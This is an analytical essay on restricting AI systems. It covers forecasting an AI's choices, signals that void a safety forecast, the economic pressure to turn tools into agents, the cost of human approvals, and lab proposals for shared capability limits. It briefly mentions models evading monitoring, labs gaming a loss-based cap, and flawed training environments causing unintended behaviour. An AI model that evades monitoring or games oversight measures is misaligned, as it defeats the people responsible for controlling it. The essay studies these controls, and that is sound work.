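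The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. If 90% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, A would help at least 90% of patients and B at most 55%, so the AI would not choose B. Observing the AI in several environments can also narrow the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any choice if the AI learns that conditions have changed and nobody knows how.

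These theorems are about what a competent AI will choose, so they concern propensity rather than capability. Designers can sometimes avoid the uncertainty about that choice by restricting the design. If the hospital's software can order only treatment A, the AI cannot order treatment B, even if it predicts that B would work better.

### Changes that void a forecast

Even a well-tested forecast applies only to the system as tested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that people maintain from the start of development until the system is retired. Goemans and colleagues want the safety case to include a procedure for revising the argument when circumstances change, and another for taking the system offline quickly. The table lists four changes that should trigger a new forecast and, for each one, a signal an operator could watch for.

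| Change | Why the old forecast may fail | Signal to watch |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or a new scaffold | The system can take new actions, or use its existing skills better | The tool list or scaffold code no longer matches the tested version |
| More steps | Longer runs can complete harder tasks | Tokens per task, counted across sessions, exceed the tested maximum |
| Retrained weights | Training can add abilities or restore missing ones | The cryptographic fingerprint of the weights changes |
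| Connection to other systems | Abilities can combine into new ones | A new credential, shared folder or source of messages appears |

A new scaffold can change a system's performance even if the model and its permissions stay the same. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one. The best scaffold corrected 1,717 of the weaker model's errors and introduced 105 new ones. An operator should therefore compare both the whole scaffold and the list of tools with the tested versions.

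Small increases in the number of steps can add up. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its cybersecurity tests by roughly the same amount. An operator who doubles the limit four times, judging each change too small to matter, will have raised it sixteenfold.

Fingerprints work only for someone who holds the weights. A customer who rents a model can instead run the same set of questions every day and investigate when the score leaves its usual range. This could miss a change in an ability that the questions don't cover, so the set should include some of the tasks the model is supposed to be unable to do. When someone connects another system, the operator can recalculate the capability closure and check whether it now contains anything forbidden.

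Heavier use makes rare events more likely, even though the system's capabilities stay the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes tracking the highest probability of an unwanted response across all requests so far. From this, an operator can estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. The method was designed for growth in the number of requests, and the paper does not study changes in the kind of request.

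All of these signals require control over the running system. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control and can't take the copies offline, so the forecast made before release has to allow for all four changes.

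## What the restrictions cost and who would pay

Even if a developer's bound on a system's capabilities holds in every test, the system still has to compete with others that have no such limit. If customers prefer those, few people will use the restricted system, however well its developer understands it.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that competition favours AI agents over tool AIs, which give people information and leave them to act on it. Branwen expected agents to earn more money and learn better.

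The economic argument starts from what customers pay for. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. A person who approves each action also tends to become the slowest part of the process. Suppose people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and software does the rest s times faster than before. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the whole job then speeds up by a factor of

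1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a supervisor causes a fraction h of the delay in a program's decisions, improving the program can speed up those decisions only by a factor of less than 1/h. For example, if a supervisor causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can more than double their speed.

The supervisor may not improve the results either. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong thing.

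The learning argument is that choosing what to study is a kind of action. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time, so it needs 10 tests. A system that chooses all its tests in advance would need 1,023 to guarantee the answer. Branwen describes similar choices throughout a network's training and operation, including which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and which examples to train on.

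Branwen also gives a short proof. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. If T is the set of things a tool can do and A is the larger set open to an agent, then for any measure of performance V

max of V over T ≤ max of V over A

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But the inequality also holds if V measures harm, so the extra options that let an agent do better also raise the maximum damage it could do.

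### General methods against hand-built structure

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a related argument from the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their understanding of a subject into their programs, only for programs that relied on more computation to overtake those programs. In chess, deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. The same pattern followed in Go about 20 years later. Statistical methods won in speech recognition, and networks that learned from data replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps at first and then holds progress back, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

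This is a serious problem for some of the restrictions and barely affects others. Cognitive emulation is the most vulnerable because it requires systems to reason in human-like steps, and a pipeline of modules is also vulnerable if its designer decides how to divide each problem. But a spending cap puts no human knowledge into the model, and it works just as well with a better model.

Narrow training falls between hand-built systems and general ones. The networks that learned Hex could play only one game, but they learned it by playing against themselves, one of the general methods Sutton recommends. So although Sutton's history shows that general methods beat hand-built ones, it doesn't show whether a model trained on everything beats a model trained on one subject.

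### What has happened since

Branwen's economic argument has held up well. Companies now sell agents as major products. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, quotes Bengio explaining that agents are "where they can make the fast buck". Bengio also called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

An AI system can do more than give advice and still have limits on how it acts. A trading program can buy and sell without waiting for anyone while its owner restricts what it may trade and how much. Similarly, code can check the invoice clerk's payments against a cap almost instantly. By Amdahl's law, removing the cap would save little time, so a competitor has little reason to do it. The economic pressure is mainly against restrictions that make a fast system wait for a slow person.

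The record on learning is more mixed. Reasoning models, which can decide how long to work on a problem (one of the choices Branwen listed), brought large gains. thezvi notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from stages after pretraining. But pretraining, in which a model predicts text that someone else has already collected, has since been improving quickly again.

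A model can reason at length without access to the world, by writing a long chain of thought and then returning one answer to a person. The gains from reasoning models are good evidence that reinforcement learning and more computation per question work, but much weaker evidence that a system must control bank accounts or laboratories to become intelligent.

### Generalists in specialist fields

Protein design used to require specialised biology models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that its general models can now do it with reasoning and code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.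 In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each target.

The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein structures, reported a rate of 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't establish that the specialised model is nearly twice as good. In a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a given feature, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. OpenAI's newest internal model did better, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, but nobody had yet confirmed that result in a laboratory. A designer who chooses a specialised model today for its quality may have the weaker system within a year, though the laboratory results still depended on specialised models for part of the work.

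Specialist models have a more durable advantage in running cost. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 billion parameters needs about a hundredth of the computation per token that a model with 100 billion does. If the larger model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a 500-token document, while the smaller one returns only a label, the larger model uses about 500 times as much computation.

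O'Brien and colleagues relied on this difference when they used a small classifier to help filter their training data, using less than 1% as much computation as training took. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two, so processing the same text with a model as large as the one they were training would have added about a third to the computation. Small models suit jobs like this, which involve a huge volume of text and a simple output.

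If a specialist model costs €20,000 to train and saves one cent per document, it pays for itself after two million documents. A small firm with 5,000 documents a year would do better to rent a general model.

A model that its user controls can also suit regulated work better. A hospital that runs its own small model can keep using the approved version, whereas a supplier may update a rented model without notice. If the model has a narrow job, the reviewer also has fewer tasks to test. A hospital could get both benefits from a general model if it held the weights, froze them and let the model do only one job. But the general model would cost more to run, and its weights would contain many more abilities for someone to misuse.

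### How to price a restriction

The drawbacks of a restriction are lower task success, added human time, and the extra computation that the restricted system needs to match the quality of an unrestricted one. A developer can measure this extra computation by giving the restricted system more attempts or a larger model until both systems succeed equally often.

Developers who insist on readable steps give up designs that pass internal state between tokens. Judging by the small models that Wang and colleagues trained, this restriction could require up to 50% more training text.

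More computation can't always recover the performance lost to restrictions. CaMeL lowered the strongest models' performance on maintenance tasks by 13.4 percentage points, largely because the models had to plan before seeing any data. Repeating the attempt doesn't supply the missing information.

Human time is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task, and 10% of them need approval at three minutes each. That adds

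200 × 0.10 × 3 = 60 minutes

The table shows what this hour would cost, using invented figures. It assumes the operator notices failures and retries with the same chance of success each time, so the cost per completed task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

| | Unrestricted agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per attempt | €4 | €5 |
| Approvals per attempt, at €35 an hour | None | €35 |
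| Success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Cost per completed task | €5 | €57 |

About €50 of the €57 cost per completed task goes to approvals. If better rules reduced the share of actions that need approval from 10% to 2%, approval time would fall from an hour to 12 minutes and the cost per completed task to €17. Designers should therefore look for approvals that code can replace before trying to reduce computation.

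If a person would need 16 hours to do the task by hand, at a cost of €560, the restricted agent saves about 90% at €57. Customers would be happy to pay that if no one sold the unrestricted agent for a tenth of the price.

The delay also matters more as models get faster. If the agent's work takes an hour, approvals double the total to two hours. If the next model does the same work in six minutes, approvals raise the total from six minutes to 66, which is 11 times as long. These figures assume that someone starts reviewing each request as soon as it arrives. If each request waits 15 minutes first, the 20 requests add another five hours.

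### Who bears the cost

The company using the agent pays for the approvals, its customers wait longer, and the developer may lose sales. Much of the benefit goes to people who have no part in the purchase, such as a supplier whose bank details the agent would otherwise have leaked.

Liability can make the company take those people into account. The restricted agent costs about €52 more per completed task. If it prevents a loss of €100,000, it is worth buying when that loss would otherwise occur more than about once in 1,900 tasks. A company has a financial reason to make this comparison if it must pay full compensation, but not if it owes none.

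Liability works less well for very large losses. Suppose a €10 million loss occurs once in 190,000 tasks. The average loss is still about €52 per task, but a company with only €1 million can pay at most a tenth of the damage, so it would count the risk as about €5 per task. For disasters that no company could pay for, a legislator would need to require insurance or set rules that apply before any harm occurs.

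Large buyers can share the cost through procurement. If a health service requires every bidder to offer the same restriction, no bidder can undercut the others by leaving it out, and the health service pays for it through the contract price. The contract has to describe the restriction precisely enough to test, and the requirement covers only what that buyer purchases.

Laboratories already bear some of the burden alone. OpenAI said its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Pachocki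 acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

An agreement could lower these costs. Suppose a restriction costs a laboratory €1 billion a year because its products become less useful, and another €4 billion because customers leave for an unrestricted rival. If both laboratories adopt the restriction, each loses only the €1 billion. But either could still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so each needs a way to check on the other.

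### Limits that laboratories might share

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but each laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before exceeding a limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

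Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, and they suggested perplexity as a common measure. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal gives a laboratory little assurance that its rivals will comply.

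Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned against relying on pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the objections that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and that a laboratory could evade the limit with almost no effort by making its measured loss look worse.

Kaplan also warns that if an agreement capped only pretraining, laboratories would put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The cap could therefore make propensities worse while capabilities kept growing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another problem from Anthropic's post, which is that laboratories could use the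 waiting time to find better training methods and so advance faster once the limit rose.

Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would cover more of what matters, but they bring back the problems of elicitation, since a laboratory close to a limit has an incentive not to look hard for its model's best performance.

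A cap on training computation would be easier to understand, but better methods can make it obsolete. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many used far less. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

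### The case for keeping AI a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants much stricter limits. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025) argues against building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until people can guarantee they are safe. Systems with only one of these features are the least worrying, and those with two need more care. AlphaGo, for example, was extremely capable but narrow, so it belongs in the least worrying group.

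In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little. Society doesn't need an artificial physicist to do better nuclear physics, because it already has physicists who could use better tools. Developers could also combine components into broader systems that people can monitor, though the combined system would need its own bound. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer, but thinks waiting is worth it, because people could still build the more powerful systems later, while a disaster might be permanent.

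Waiting would harm particular people, such as patients who die before a cure is found. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, though Amodei also wants development to slow. Aguirre's claim that tools would provide almost everything people want is a judgement that depends on how much of the benefit comes from systems that act for themselves. If Branwen is right about learning, the tools would also improve more slowly.

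Aguirre would enforce the limits through law. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, lists measures including tracking the computation used for AI, capping it through law and hardware, and making developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable for harm. Aguirre also wants the US government to fund an "Apollo project" for controllable and secure systems, so taxpayers would pay part of the cost.

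### Rivals who do not comply

Restrictions adopted in one place may just move the work elsewhere. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that developers can generally evade a local ban by relocating, so it treats prohibitions as an international matter.

Even domestic limits have been hard to make binding. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

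Amodei (2026) has proposed legislation instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out principles for AI laws and argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. A law would bind every laboratory in the country, including those that refused to sign an accord. But the choice of restriction can favour some companies over others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to giving Amodei so much influence over the rules when Anthropic is leading the race. Karpf supports regulation because it changes what companies find profitable, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

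The hardest case is a rival country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so if the United States slowed down alone, either China would overtake it or it would speed up again. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development early, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

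A deal is uncertain. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, The Star reported (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

A rival that ignores the rules could also be an attacker. If criminals use agents that act without approval, a company whose defensive agent waits an hour for approvals could lose its data before the agent responds. The company could let the agent disconnect a suspicious computer immediately and require approval only for reconnecting it or deleting files. This still limits the agent without delaying its most important action, but the designer has to know in advance which actions will be urgent.

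The more a restriction burdens a developer, the more it depends on other developers complying too. A company can on its own cap its agent's spending or filter a few subjects from its training data, because these measures are a small burden. Requiring approval for every tenth action is much harder to sustain alone, and giving up autonomous general systems altogether is harder still. If negotiations with China failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. A laboratory would then have the most reason to drop its burdensome restrictions.
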